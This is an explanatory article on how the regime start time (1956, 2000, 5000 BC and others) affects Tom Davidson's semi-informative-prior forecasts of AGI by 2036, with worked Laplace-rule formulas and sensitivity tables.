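# The regime start time in Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors for AGI timelines

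## What the report estimates and where the start date enters

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) forecasts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. By AGI he means a computer program, or a collection of narrower programs working together, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He puts the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%, given that it did not exist at the end of 2020, and assumptions he finds plausible give anywhere from 1% to 18%. For 2100 his central figure is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. He chose 2036 so that his estimate could be compared with one in a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who gave "transformative" AI a better than 10% chance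 within twenty years.

Davidson's forecast uses only the effort that people had put into AI and the fact that this effort had not yet produced AGI. He counts the failures from a date he calls the regime start time. He mostly uses 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people take as the beginning of AI research.

### A forecaster in isolation

Davidson frames his question as a thought experiment in which someone goes into isolation in 1956 and receives one bulletin a year. The bulletin lists the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researcher-years and the amount of computing power, and says whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI being developed by a given later year.

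The person may still use common sense and general history. They can consider that a serious academic field has set out to build AGI, that science and engineering have reached many ambitious goals in the last few centuries, and that inventions that transform society as much as AGI would are very rare. This is what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the outside view, which judges a project by how similar projects have fared rather than by its own details. The isolation is not complete, because Davidson also admits the opinion of most relevant experts that AGI is feasible in principle, citing a 2017 survey of AI researchers.

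However, the person is not allowed to know anything about what AI systems can do. Davidson excludes AI methods and achievements, comparisons between AI systems and humans, guesses about what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come, and AI researchers' forecasts. He excludes even the modest argument that AGI will not arrive before 2023 because the best systems are still some way from it.

Davidson limited himself to the outside view because his colleague Ajeya Cotra had already built an inside-view forecast by estimating how much computation AGI would need and when somebody could afford it. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary of the work, he offers the outside view as a starting point that readers can adjust as they take in evidence like Cotra's.

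Davidson's estimate leaves out most evidence about AI progress, and in 2021 he conceded that his probabilities for the next few years were too high, since the best systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. If one rules out AGI before the end of 2025 on those grounds, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. More recent evidence has moved forecasts in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, reports that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models built on computing trends now fall in the 2030s. The 8% is therefore an estimate for a forecaster isolated from such evidence, and a poor guide to what anyone who has followed AI since 2021 should believe.

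### Laplace's rule and the 20% figure

Davidson starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to sunrises. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far. The simple frequency of past sunrises gives a 100% probability that it will rise tomorrow, which is far too high if N is three.

Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability p of success. Before the first observation he gave every value of p between 0 and 1 equal weight, which makes the probability of the first sunrise 1/2. After s successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

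(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Two sunrises in two days thus give 3/4. One can read the formula as a plain frequency with two imaginary days added to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts that he believed the Earth to be 5,000 years old and so counted 1,826,213 sunrises, which gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the sun fails to rise tomorrow. That figure depends on where the count begins. Laplace also warned, though many later readers ignored it, that the rule holds only for someone who knows nothing else about why the sun rises, and that anyone who understands the mechanism should be far more confident that it will.

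For AGI, a trial is a calendar year and a success is a year in which somebody builds it. Davidson places the start at the end of 1956, so the first trial is 1957, and by the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes. Each failure multiplies the weight on every value of p by (1 − p), the probability of that failure. High values of p therefore lose weight fastest. After 64 failures the average value of p is

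∫ p(1 − p)⁶⁴ dp / ∫ (1 − p)⁶⁴ dp = 1/66,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the same 1/66 that the formula gives with s = 0 and n = 64, and it is the probability of AGI in 2021. If 2021 fails too, the probability for 2022 is 1/67, and so on down to 1/81 for 2036. The chance that all sixteen years fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

since each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036. (The full version of the report prints this product with one factor too many, ending in 81/82. The slip is worth about one percentage point.)

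Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen applied the rule to this subject before Davidson, as one argument in a working paper. They were forecasting a different event, the moment when people gain a clear idea of how much progress AGI still requires. They compared it to an aircraft that starts taxiing to the runway some time before it takes off, a comparison quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New Paper*.

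Davidson works through the calculation in order to reject it. Applied from the beginning, the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research. For the first ten years it gives

1 − (1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11) = 10/11,

or 91%. Ambitious research does not go like that. Davidson lists eleven scientific and technological efforts that did succeed, and even among those the median time to completion was 75 years. Switching to another standard expression of ignorance, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of p close to 0 and 1, brings the ten-year figure down only to 82%.

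The early optimism of Laplace's rule still raises the 2036 figure after 64 years of failure, because a lower starting probability would give a lower probability for 2036. Under the rule, the record of failure is the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year, but a sensible person in 1956 would have doubted it without any record. Laplace himself warned that someone who knows more about the sun should be more confident that it will rise tomorrow. Similarly, someone who knows how long hard projects take should be less confident that AGI will come next year.

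Another fault of the rule is that its early predictions depend on how time is divided into trials. For the same first ten years of research, it gives an 83% chance of success if they are divided into five two-year trials, and 99% if they are divided into 120 monthly trials.

### The four inputs

Davidson keeps the trials and the updating on failure but varies four quantities that the calculation above held fixed. Setting all four defines an update rule, which turns a record of failures into a probability.

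| Input | What it sets | Laplace calculation | Davidson's central case for yearly trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance of success on the first trial, before any failure | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes | How fast failures lower the estimate; the fewer there are, the faster it falls | 1 | 1 |
| Trial definition | The unit of effort that counts as one attempt | Calendar year | Calendar year |
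| Regime start time | The date from which failures count | 1956 | 1956 |

The first-trial probability represents how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it. With one virtual success, a value of 1/N means a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so someone in 1956 who chose 1/300 would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

The name "virtual successes" comes from the imaginary days in Laplace's formula. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without AGI. The estimate for the next year then falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 unreasonably large and the drop to 1/105 unreasonably small, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. He defends this preference only as a judgment about how surprising fifty failures should be.

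Davidson tries several definitions of a trial, including a year, a 1% increase in total researcher-years, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used on one AI system. Under any of these definitions, dividing the same effort into smaller trials barely changes the forecast if the first-trial probability shrinks along with the trial. For example, if one fixes the chance of AGI in the first twenty years of effort at 10%, monthly and yearly trials give practically the same forecast.

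Davidson chooses the first-trial probability by looking at four reference classes, or groups of comparable cases: technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, other ambitious technologies under development in 2020, and notable mathematical conjectures. He takes the record of scientific fields, which he trusts most, as evidence against very low values, and the rarity of transformative inventions as evidence against high ones. He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best single guess of 1/300, and describes all of the arguments as fairly weak.

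That weakness matters because no other input changes the answer as much. With yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success, the range of first-trial probabilities gives a probability of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to about 9%, and 1/300 gives about 4%. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the framework, gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself, which would be 1/25, twelve times Davidson's figure.

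The headline estimate is 8% rather than 4% mainly because of the other trial definitions. The number of AI researchers and the computing power available to them were both growing fast, so each coming year contains more trials under those definitions. Davidson averages over several update rules. He sets their initial weights by intuition, then reduces the weight of rules that gave a high probability to AGI by 2020. In the central case, rules based on time, researcher-years and computing power start with 30% each, and the possibility that AGI is impossible gets the remaining 10%. For the low and high ends of the range, he changes several inputs together, including the start date. A 1956 start gets all of the weight in the 1% estimate, 85% in the central estimate and 20% in the 18% estimate.

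### What the start date means

Davidson defines the regime start time as a date for which "failure to develop AGI before that time tells us very little" about how likely later trials are to succeed. Nobody built AGI in 1850, but no research program was trying to, so the isolated forecaster learns almost nothing from that year. The word "regime" reflects a further assumption that every trial from the start date onward has the same unknown chance of success, so a failed trial in the 1960s counts as much as one in the 2010s.

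Elsewhere Davidson describes the date more loosely, as the time when serious efforts at AI research began. That may differ from the date given by his definition, which depends on whether failure in a given year should change anyone's mind about later years. Serious people may work on a problem for decades while they lack something essential, such as fast enough computers. A critic could therefore accept that the effort began in 1956 but deny that its first decades were a fair test.

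Earlier mathematical work offers little help in choosing a start time. Several authors had generalized Laplace's rule by replacing his equal weights with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. Davidson's framework with one virtual success is mathematically equivalent to a scheme of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Davidson notes that none of the works he cites explicitly treats the start time or the trial definition as a variable input, though he says he searched only briefly. The question hardly comes up in textbook cases, since a series of coin tosses starts with the first toss.

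The start date affects only the number of past failures in the calculation. With yearly trials, a 1956 start gives 64 failures by the end of 2020, a 1946 start gives 74, and a 1966 start gives 54. In each case, there are 16 more trials from 2021 through 2036.

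## How moving the start date changes the probability

How much each past failure lowers the forecast depends on two of the other inputs. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N, the number of virtual successes as v, and the number of failed trials since the start date as n. Davidson's update rule then gives the probability that the next trial succeeds as

1 / (N + n/v).

The probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/N before any failures, and each failure adds 1/v to the denominator, where v is the number of virtual successes. With one virtual success, N failures halve the starting probability. A forecaster who starts at 1/100 reaches 1/200 after 100 failures and 1/400 after another 200.

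If each calendar year is one trial, a start at the end of 1956 gives n = 64 at the end of 2020, and a start at the end of 2000 gives n = 20.

### From one year to sixteen

A forecast for 2036 needs the probability that at least one of the next m trials succeeds. With v = 1, the next trial fails with probability

1 − 1/(N + n) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n).

If it does fail, n goes up by one, so the trial after it fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. The chance that all m trials fail is

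(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1).

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, as in the Laplace calculation, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

m / (N + n + m − 1).

In Davidson's central case, N is 300 and m is 16. A 1956 start gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2%. A 2000 start gives 16/(300 + 20 + 15) = 16/335, or 4.8%. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 of the 64 failures and raises the forecast by about half a percentage point.

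### Five start dates

Davidson computes the probability of AGI by 2036 for five start dates and several first-trial probabilities. Besides 1956, he tries 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work; 1650, when philosophers began treating rational thought as a system of symbols; 1945, the year of the first digital computer; and 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable. The formula above reproduces every percentage in his table.

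| Start date | Failed trials by the end of 2020 | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 64 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 75 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 370 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | about 7,000 | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the three modern start dates give the same probability to two significant figures. With 1/50, the 2000 start gives a probability about one and a half times that of the 1956 start. The effect depends on the size of the denominator, N + n + m − 1. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 reduces the denominator by 44, which is about 4% of its 1956 value when the first-trial probability is 1/1000 (1,079) and about 34% when it is 1/50 (129).

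Davidson illustrates this with a traveler who lands in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveler initially put the chance of rain on any given day at 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/12, but if the initial estimate was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60. The ten dry days add ten days to the median wait for rain in both cases, but this raises the wait from one day to eleven in the first case and only from 49 to 59 in the second. Similarly, moving the AGI start date later to drop 44 failures takes 44 years off the median wait from the end of 2020. The wait falls from 363 years to 319 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 65 years to 21 with Laplace's 1/2.

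A forecaster who in 1956 gave AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year would have given an 82% chance (299/363) to 64 years passing without it. A forecaster using Laplace's rule of succession would have given that a 1/65 chance. The first forecaster saw roughly what they expected and has little reason to revise their estimate, so counting fewer of those years would barely change it.

This limits how much a later start date can raise the probability of AGI by 2036. If no year before 2021 counts as a trial, then n = 0, and with N = 300 the probability is 16/315, or 5.1%, which is the most that any start date up to 2020 can give. By comparison, keeping the 1956 start but changing the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100 raises the forecast to 8.9%.

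With a very early start, there are about 7,000 failures on record, so changing N from 50 to 300 makes almost no difference, and every first-trial probability in the table gives about 0.2%. Davidson calls this result misleading because it counts a year in antiquity as heavily as a year of modern research, and he later gives the ancient years less weight.

After varying the start date and the number of virtual successes, Davidson widens his range for yearly trials only slightly, from 1.5–9% to 1–10%, and leaves his central estimate at about 4%. A late start alone could raise the top of the range from 9% to 12%. The table supports this small adjustment for modern start dates. But a 1650 start cuts the 1/100 forecast from 8.9% to 3.3%, so someone who takes that date seriously without discounting the earlier years would have to lower the top of the range considerably.

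### Laplace's rule and the Pareto distribution

Under Laplace's rule N is only 2, so the probability depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Starting in 1800 gives 16/237, or 7%, starting in 1956 gives 20%, and starting in 2000 gives 16/37, or 43%. Davidson reports the 7% and the 43% in a sensitivity analysis and warns readers not to trust them, because they rest on a first-trial probability of 1/2. The start date matters much less when the first-trial probability is low. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 more than doubles the forecast under Laplace's rule, but raises it by only about an eighth with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

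Fallenstein and Mennen's forecast belongs at the sensitive end. They used a Pareto distribution, a curve that begins high and falls away slowly in a long tail. Davidson notes that their version is what Laplace's rule turns into when one divides time into ever shorter trials. After T years without success, it gives the chance of success within the next t years as

t / (T + t).

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend the same formula for any event that has not yet happened. They give the example of a region with no earthquakes in ten years of records. Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of a second decade without earthquakes if the first decade is treated as one trial, and 11/21 if it is treated as ten yearly trials. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 1/2, which the formula gives directly.

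The formula has no N in it, so a forecaster can change the result only by picking another start date. For AGI by 2036, it gives 16/80, or 20%, from a 1956 start and 16/36, or 44%, from a 2000 start. It also implies that a project that has failed for twenty years has an even chance of succeeding in the next twenty, and the same holds for any other period. Davidson finds this sensible after a very long run of failures but absurd at the beginning, when one failed year would imply a 50% chance of success in the next. Sevilla and Erdil similarly expect their rule to do worst when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the period of observation has been short. AGI with a 2000 start date fits both conditions fairly well.

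This kind of rule affects planning as well as forecasting. Fallenstein and Mennen, in a conclusion quoted by MIRI, say that a Pareto distribution warrants much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. If the start date alone determines how much probability lies in the near term, a weakly supported choice of date also affects how much emphasis those strategies get.

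*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticizes a related rule by astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, which predicts how much longer something will last from its age alone. In 1993, the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, and Gott's rule predicted with 95% confidence that it would last between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. The paper argues that the upper end is far too large, and that a sensible prior should include one or more time scales based on what is known about the thing. Davidson's rule includes such a time scale, N, which represents how long a hard research project might be expected to take. Its forecast therefore doesn't depend only on the field's age.

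N loses its influence once n/v is much larger than N. All of Davidson's update rules then behave approximately like a Pareto distribution, and the probability again depends almost entirely on the start date. This happens with the 5000 BC start. With a 1956 start and N = 300, it would take many more centuries of failure.

In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson calls the choice of start date a "much less severe" problem than the rule's 50% chance of success on the first trial. Most of the spread from 7% to 43% across start dates results from that 50%, and a lower first-trial probability shrinks it. Where no date stands out, Davidson recommends averaging over several plausible ones. A simple average over 1945, 1956 and 2000 gives 27% under Laplace's rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same average gives 4.4%, close to the 4.2% for 1956 alone.

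The start date also matters more when there are fewer virtual successes, because the update rule divides the number of failures, n, by the number of virtual successes, v. With half a virtual success, each failure counts double. Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036 for a 1956 start are then 3.6% with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 6.4% with 1/100. The same rule gives 4.4% and 9.9% for a 2000 start. In the limit of infinitely many virtual successes, the start date has no effect. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then stays the same every year, which gives 5.2% by 2036. Davidson rejects that limit because a forecaster who adopted it would be no more doubtful after ten thousand years of failure than after four.

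### An earlier start as a lower first-trial probability

With one virtual success, the update rule depends only on the sum of N and n. Someone who began at 1/10 and has seen ten failures therefore gives the next trial a 1/20 chance of success, as does someone who began at 1/20 and has seen none. After ten more failures, both will give the next trial a 1/30 chance. Davidson shows that their whole distributions over the unknown chance of success are identical, so they will update in the same way on any later evidence.

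An earlier start date is therefore equivalent to a lower first-trial probability in 1956. Davidson's example uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a start in 5000 BC. Under one of his weightings, the years from then until 1956 amount to 139 modern trials. Counting those 139 failures lowers the probability in 1956 to 1/(100 + 139), or 1/239. Starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/239 gives the same results from then on. Both methods give 5.0% for AGI by 2036, compared with 8.9% for a 1956 start at 1/100.

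The footnote that contains this example also gives a general formula, which mistakenly multiplies the earlier failures by v, the number of virtual successes. Davidson's update rule divides them by v. The two versions agree only when v = 1, as in the worked example, so that result is unaffected. With half a virtual success, each failure counts double, so the 139 failures should lower the probability from 1/100 to 1/378, which gives a 3.0% forecast for 2036. The footnote's formula gives about 1/170 and a forecast of 5.0%. Davidson's table of results for different numbers of virtual successes follows the correct rule.

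Subtracting failures converts a later start date into an earlier one. Starting in 2000 at 1/300 is equivalent to starting in 1956 at 1/256, a tiny change compared with Davidson's range of 1/1000 to 1/100. Starting in 2000 at 1/100 is equivalent to 1/56 in 1956, which is near the limit of what Davidson would defend, since he thinks it would be difficult to justify anything above 1/50. Starting in 2000 at 1/50 is equivalent to 1/6 in 1956, far beyond that limit. Laplace's rule with a 2000 start has no 1956 equivalent, because it gives a probability of AGI by 2036 above 20%, the most that a 1956 start with one virtual success can give at any first-trial probability.

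Two people who disagree about the start date may therefore be disagreeing about how hard AGI should have looked in 1956. Someone who picks a low first-trial probability because earlier centuries produced no thinking machines, and then also moves the start date back to include those centuries as failures, counts the same evidence twice.

### Years without AGI since 2020

All the forecasts for 2036 above assume only that AGI did not exist at the end of 2020. Davidson published no update of the individual rules for later years, but the closed formula supplies one. Suppose one judges that AGI, by his definition, did not exist at the end of 2025 either. There are then five more failures and only 11 trials left, from 2026 through 2036. Calculated this way, the probability of AGI by 2036 is:

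| First-trial probability | Start date | Given no AGI by the end of 2020 | Given no AGI by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 1956 | 16/379 = 4.2% | 11/379 = 2.9% |
| 1/300 | 2000 | 16/335 = 4.8% | 11/335 = 3.3% |
| 1/100 | 1956 | 16/179 = 8.9% | 11/179 = 6.1% |
| 1/100 | 2000 | 16/135 = 12% | 11/135 = 8.1% |

Each year that passes adds one to n and takes one from m, so the denominators do not change. The forecast for 2036 therefore falls by the same amount each year, which is 1/379 in the central case with a 1956 start. The ratio between the forecasts for two start dates also stays the same, whatever year the forecasts are made. A 2000 start gives a probability about 13% higher than a 1956 start if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and about 33% higher if it is 1/100.

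Almost all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.9% comes from having fewer years left. Counting only the 11 remaining trials but ignoring the five new failures gives 11/374, which also rounds to 2.9%. If the forecast made at the end of 2025 instead covers sixteen years, to 2041, the 1956 start still gives 4.2%.

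## Why 1956, and the case for other dates

Starting the regime in 1945, 1956 or 2000 gives similar forecasts if the first-trial probability is 1/300. The choice of date therefore matters most to someone considering a much earlier start or using a first-trial probability high enough for a late start to raise the forecast noticeably.

### The Dartmouth workshop

The case for 1956 is that researchers first organized around the goal of building AGI that year. In 1955, John McCarthy and his co-organizers proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, conjecturing that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Davidson also cites Stuart Russell, author of a best-selling AI textbook, who writes that the field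 has always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI.

A field can have AGI as a goal without making a serious attempt at it. Davidson concedes in a footnote that AI in 1956 might have looked like a young branch of computer science, and possibly a passing fad, rather than a field on a par with physics. He responds by also telling the isolated forecaster that AI would turn out to be a serious field and would keep AGI as a central aim.

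That helps to justify basing the first-trial probability on the record of serious fields, but it doesn't show that 1957 was as good a test as 2017. Davidson defines a yearly trial as a year of "sustained AI R&D effort" and says that a year without any research contains no trial. A year with a little research still counts in full. If each of the first twenty years counted as half a trial, there would be ten fewer failures, which is equivalent to starting in 1966. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast would rise from 4.2% to 4.3%.

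One could date serious work even later, from about 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to take over AI research. There would then be only eight failures by the end of 2020, and the forecast would be 5.0% with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 13% with 1/100. But the Dartmouth organizers stated their aim plainly, and dismissing the decades after them because researchers used the wrong methods requires knowing which methods later worked. Davidson's isolated forecaster isn't allowed to know that. A better argument for a late date would be that few researchers before the 2010s were working on AGI itself rather than narrower problems.

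There appears to be little published criticism of the start date. Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout and make readers search for them. Davidson's treatment of the start date fits the second description, since he puts both his doubt about 1956 and his definition of the 2000 date in footnotes.

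### Impossible, or merely uninformative

A start date can mean that success was impossible before it, or only that earlier failure is uninformative. Davidson's definition requires only the second meaning, and Epoch AI explains the date the same way. But he sometimes relies on the first meaning. One of his rules for trials measured in computing power assumes that nobody could build AGI before using a certain amount of computing power, and he recommends a 1966 start to anyone who thinks the field had no chance in its first ten years.

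When a trial fails, updating multiplies the weight on each possible chance of success, p, by 1 − p. But if success was known to be impossible in some year, failure was certain whatever p would later be. Every weight is then multiplied by 1, so that year's failure gives no evidence about p.

The weights can stay the same after a failure even if success was possible. If a lone inventor in 1930 had a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling on AGI, however hard the problem would prove for later researchers, failure would multiply every weight by 0.999999. Rescaling the weights to add up to one would then return them to their original values.

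A year without AGI should count as a failed attempt only if people were seriously trying to build it and could have succeeded. The start date should therefore be the later of when serious effort began and when success became possible. That date is 1956 if AGI needed only a digital computer and a research field, but about 2000 if it also needed hardware comparable to a brain.

Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether developing AGI was possible before 2000, and gives even odds to a 1956 and a 2000 start, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 in each case. The chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI is 99/163, or 61%, with the 1956 start, and 99/119, or 83%, with the 2000 start. The absence of AGI therefore raises the weight on the 2000 start from 50% to 58%. The combined probability of AGI by 2036 is about 11%, between the 8.9% from the 1956 start and the 12% from the 2000 start.

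### The first computer and the brain-sized computer

Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs, so success was impossible before the first digital computer. 1945 is therefore a good lower limit for the start time, but the years from 1946 to 1956 count as failures only if people were already seriously trying to build AGI.

The 2000 start date is, by Davidson's estimate, the first year in which $1 billion would buy machines capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. His colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate is that matching the brain's performance on cognitive tasks would take this speed. Davidson gets the date from a table of historical computing prices compiled by the research group AI Impacts.

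Both the estimate of the brain's computation and the budget could easily be different. Davidson gives two figures for the fall in the price of computing between 1956 and 2020, 11 orders of magnitude and 13.5. With either figure, the price took five or six years on average to fall by a factor of ten. The date would therefore be about five or six years later if the brain needs ten times more computation than Carlsmith's median, or if the budget should be $100 million.

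The $1 billion budget also fits poorly with Davidson's definition of AGI, which requires a program to cost no more than a human doing the same work. A program that needed a billion-dollar machine to do one person's job would cost far more. If a $1 million machine would pass, the price had to fall by another factor of a thousand, which puts the date in the mid-to-late 2010s. One could reply that a costly prototype would quickly lead to a cheap version, or that AGI needs less computation than a brain, though the second reply removes the reason for a hardware threshold at 2000.

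A more basic problem with the 2000 date is that it depends on an estimate of how much computation AGI requires, which Davidson's forecaster is not allowed to use. Davidson admits that his own rules based on biological computation depart "somewhat from the spirit of the report", and the 2000 date does too. He argues in his summary that someone in 1956 would naturally have thought of comparing machines with brains, but they could not have known Carlsmith's figure.

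### Philosophers and farmers

Davidson names no philosopher for the 1650 date, but an obvious example is Thomas Hobbes, who described reasoning as a kind of reckoning in 1651. The argument for 5000 BC is that people have always tried to automate some of their work and AGI would automate all of it, so AI researchers are continuing a very old project.

Both arguments show at most that people were trying. Nobody had a digital computer before 1945, so neither date can be right on the impossibility reading. The time it took to invent the computer is also little evidence of how hard the remaining work was. A defender could answer that this invention was part of the problem, and that centuries without a computer are evidence of how hard the whole project is, but that part was finished by 1945.

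It also matters how specific the attempt was. Davidson says a forecast for turning lead into gold should have a much earlier start date than one for AGI. The early failures are relevant to that forecast because alchemists were trying to make gold, whereas a farmer who built a better plow was not trying to automate every cognitive task.

An early start time also calls for a lower first-trial probability. Reviewers suggested that Davidson compare AGI with the time other technologies took from first idea to realization, such as computers from Babbage to Turing, or flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. His own examples of rapid progress start powered flight in 1900, but measured from the Greeks it took more than two thousand years. To be consistent, someone who dates AGI from Hobbes, in 1650, should date the comparison technologies from equally early ideas, and would then choose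 a much lower first-trial probability.

### Davidson's discount for ancient years

Davidson objects that the 5000 BC argument gives ancient years as much weight as modern ones, though he does not deny that people in antiquity were trying. Technological progress is much faster now on every measure he knows of, so an ancient year should have had a much lower chance of producing AGI than a modern one.

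Davidson tries three ways of weighting the years. The first uses world population, on the idea that twice as many people make twice as much progress. The second uses the percentage growth of the world economy. The third uses the percentage growth of French output per person, as a stand-in for technological progress in leading countries. He scales each set of weights so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average one trial each, then adds up the weights for the years before 1956.

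| Weight on years before 1956 | Failures from 5000 BC to 1956 | First-trial probability 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Technological progress | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| None | 0 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

Weighting years unequally reduces the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials, so an average year in that period counts for between a fiftieth and a thirtieth of a modern one. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then between 1% and 7% whatever the first-trial probability, compared with about 0.2% when every year counts equally. With half a virtual success, Davidson gets 1% to 5%.

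The weights are rough. Davidson ranks population as the least relevant measure and French output per person as the most relevant, but the more relevant measures have less certain data. He chose France because it has usable data and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He expects French output per person to understate ancient progress, which often increased population rather than income per person. Correcting for that would add failures and lower the forecast.

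Even large errors in the weights would not change the main conclusion. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, doubling the highest count from 220 to 440 gives a forecast of 2.0%, and halving the lowest from 139 to about 70 gives 3.6%. Another advantage of the two growth measures is that yearly growth rates (strictly, their logarithms) add up to total growth, so starting several thousand years before 5000 BC makes little difference if there was hardly any growth in that time.

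The same discount should apply to a 1650 start, though Davidson doesn't calculate it. Without the discount, the years from 1650 to 1956 count as 306 failures, which is more than any of his weightings gives for the whole period since 5000 BC. Once discounted, they must count as fewer than 220. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, a 1650 start would then give at least 4.0%, rather than the undiscounted 3.3%.

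However, all three weights measure progress or people in general, not effort directed at AGI. Even after the discount, the years before 1956 count for two to three and a half times as many failures as the 64 years of AI research that followed. That is hard to believe unless one accepts that plowmakers and weavers were working on the same problem as AI researchers. If years were weighted by the number of people trying to build AGI, almost none before the mid-twentieth century would count. Davidson's reply works best as a concession for the sake of argument, showing that even someone who accepts the ancient start need not conclude that AGI by 2036 is nearly impossible.

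A 5000 BC start may also count some evidence twice. Davidson estimates how often inventions transform society by counting two cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, in all of human history, again giving more weight to years with more technological progress. His estimates imply that this history is equivalent to between 80 and 260 modern years. Someone who lowers the first-trial probability because of this estimated frequency has already used much of the evidence that a 5000 BC start would add.

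Davidson concludes that very early start dates have "surprisingly little effect". That is true at a first-trial probability of 1/1000, but at his central value of 1/300 they cut the forecast from 4.2% to between 2.7% and 3.1%, a drop of roughly a quarter to a third. A 2000 start raises the 4.2% only to 4.8%. Yet his final estimates give some weight to late starts and none to early ones. The best justification is that the case for early dates is weak, rather than that they make no difference.

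### Steps that build on one another

Davidson gives the most space to the objection that his basic model overstates the chance of success in the first years after 1956. Researchers will probably reach AGI in stages, each depending on earlier ones, so the first few years had almost no chance of success. Yet the model implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in the first year of effort than in any other. Davidson discusses this further in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

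Davidson's simplest remedy is to start the regime in 1966. He admits this is imperfect, because the chance of success would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero in 1966, and because the need for successive steps could still matter after that. Given how uncertain the difficulty of AGI was, he thinks the yearly chance of success should not still have been low thirty years after 1956. The need for successive steps could therefore justify a start in the 1970s or early 1980s, but a 2000 start needs the separate argument about hardware.

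Davidson's second remedy is what he calls the conjunctive model, in which AGI requires several independent tasks, each with its own update rule. He chooses the first-trial probabilities so that the chance of AGI within the first hundred years stays at about 25%, the same as for a single task with a first-trial probability of 1/300. With two tasks, each has a first-trial probability of about 1/100, so the chance of finishing both in the first year is only about 1 in 10,000.

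The chance of finishing one such task within t years is t/(99 + t), so the chance of finishing both is the square of that:

- by the end of 2020, (64/163)² = 15.4%
- by the end of 2036, (80/179)² = 20.0%

Given that AGI did not exist at the end of 2020, its probability by 2036 is (0.200 − 0.154)/(1 − 0.154), or 5.4%. With a hundred tasks it is 6.9%. Both figures exceed 5.1%, the maximum for a single task at 1/300 with any start date. This is because the conjunctive model moves probability from early years to later ones, whereas a later start only removes failures from the record.

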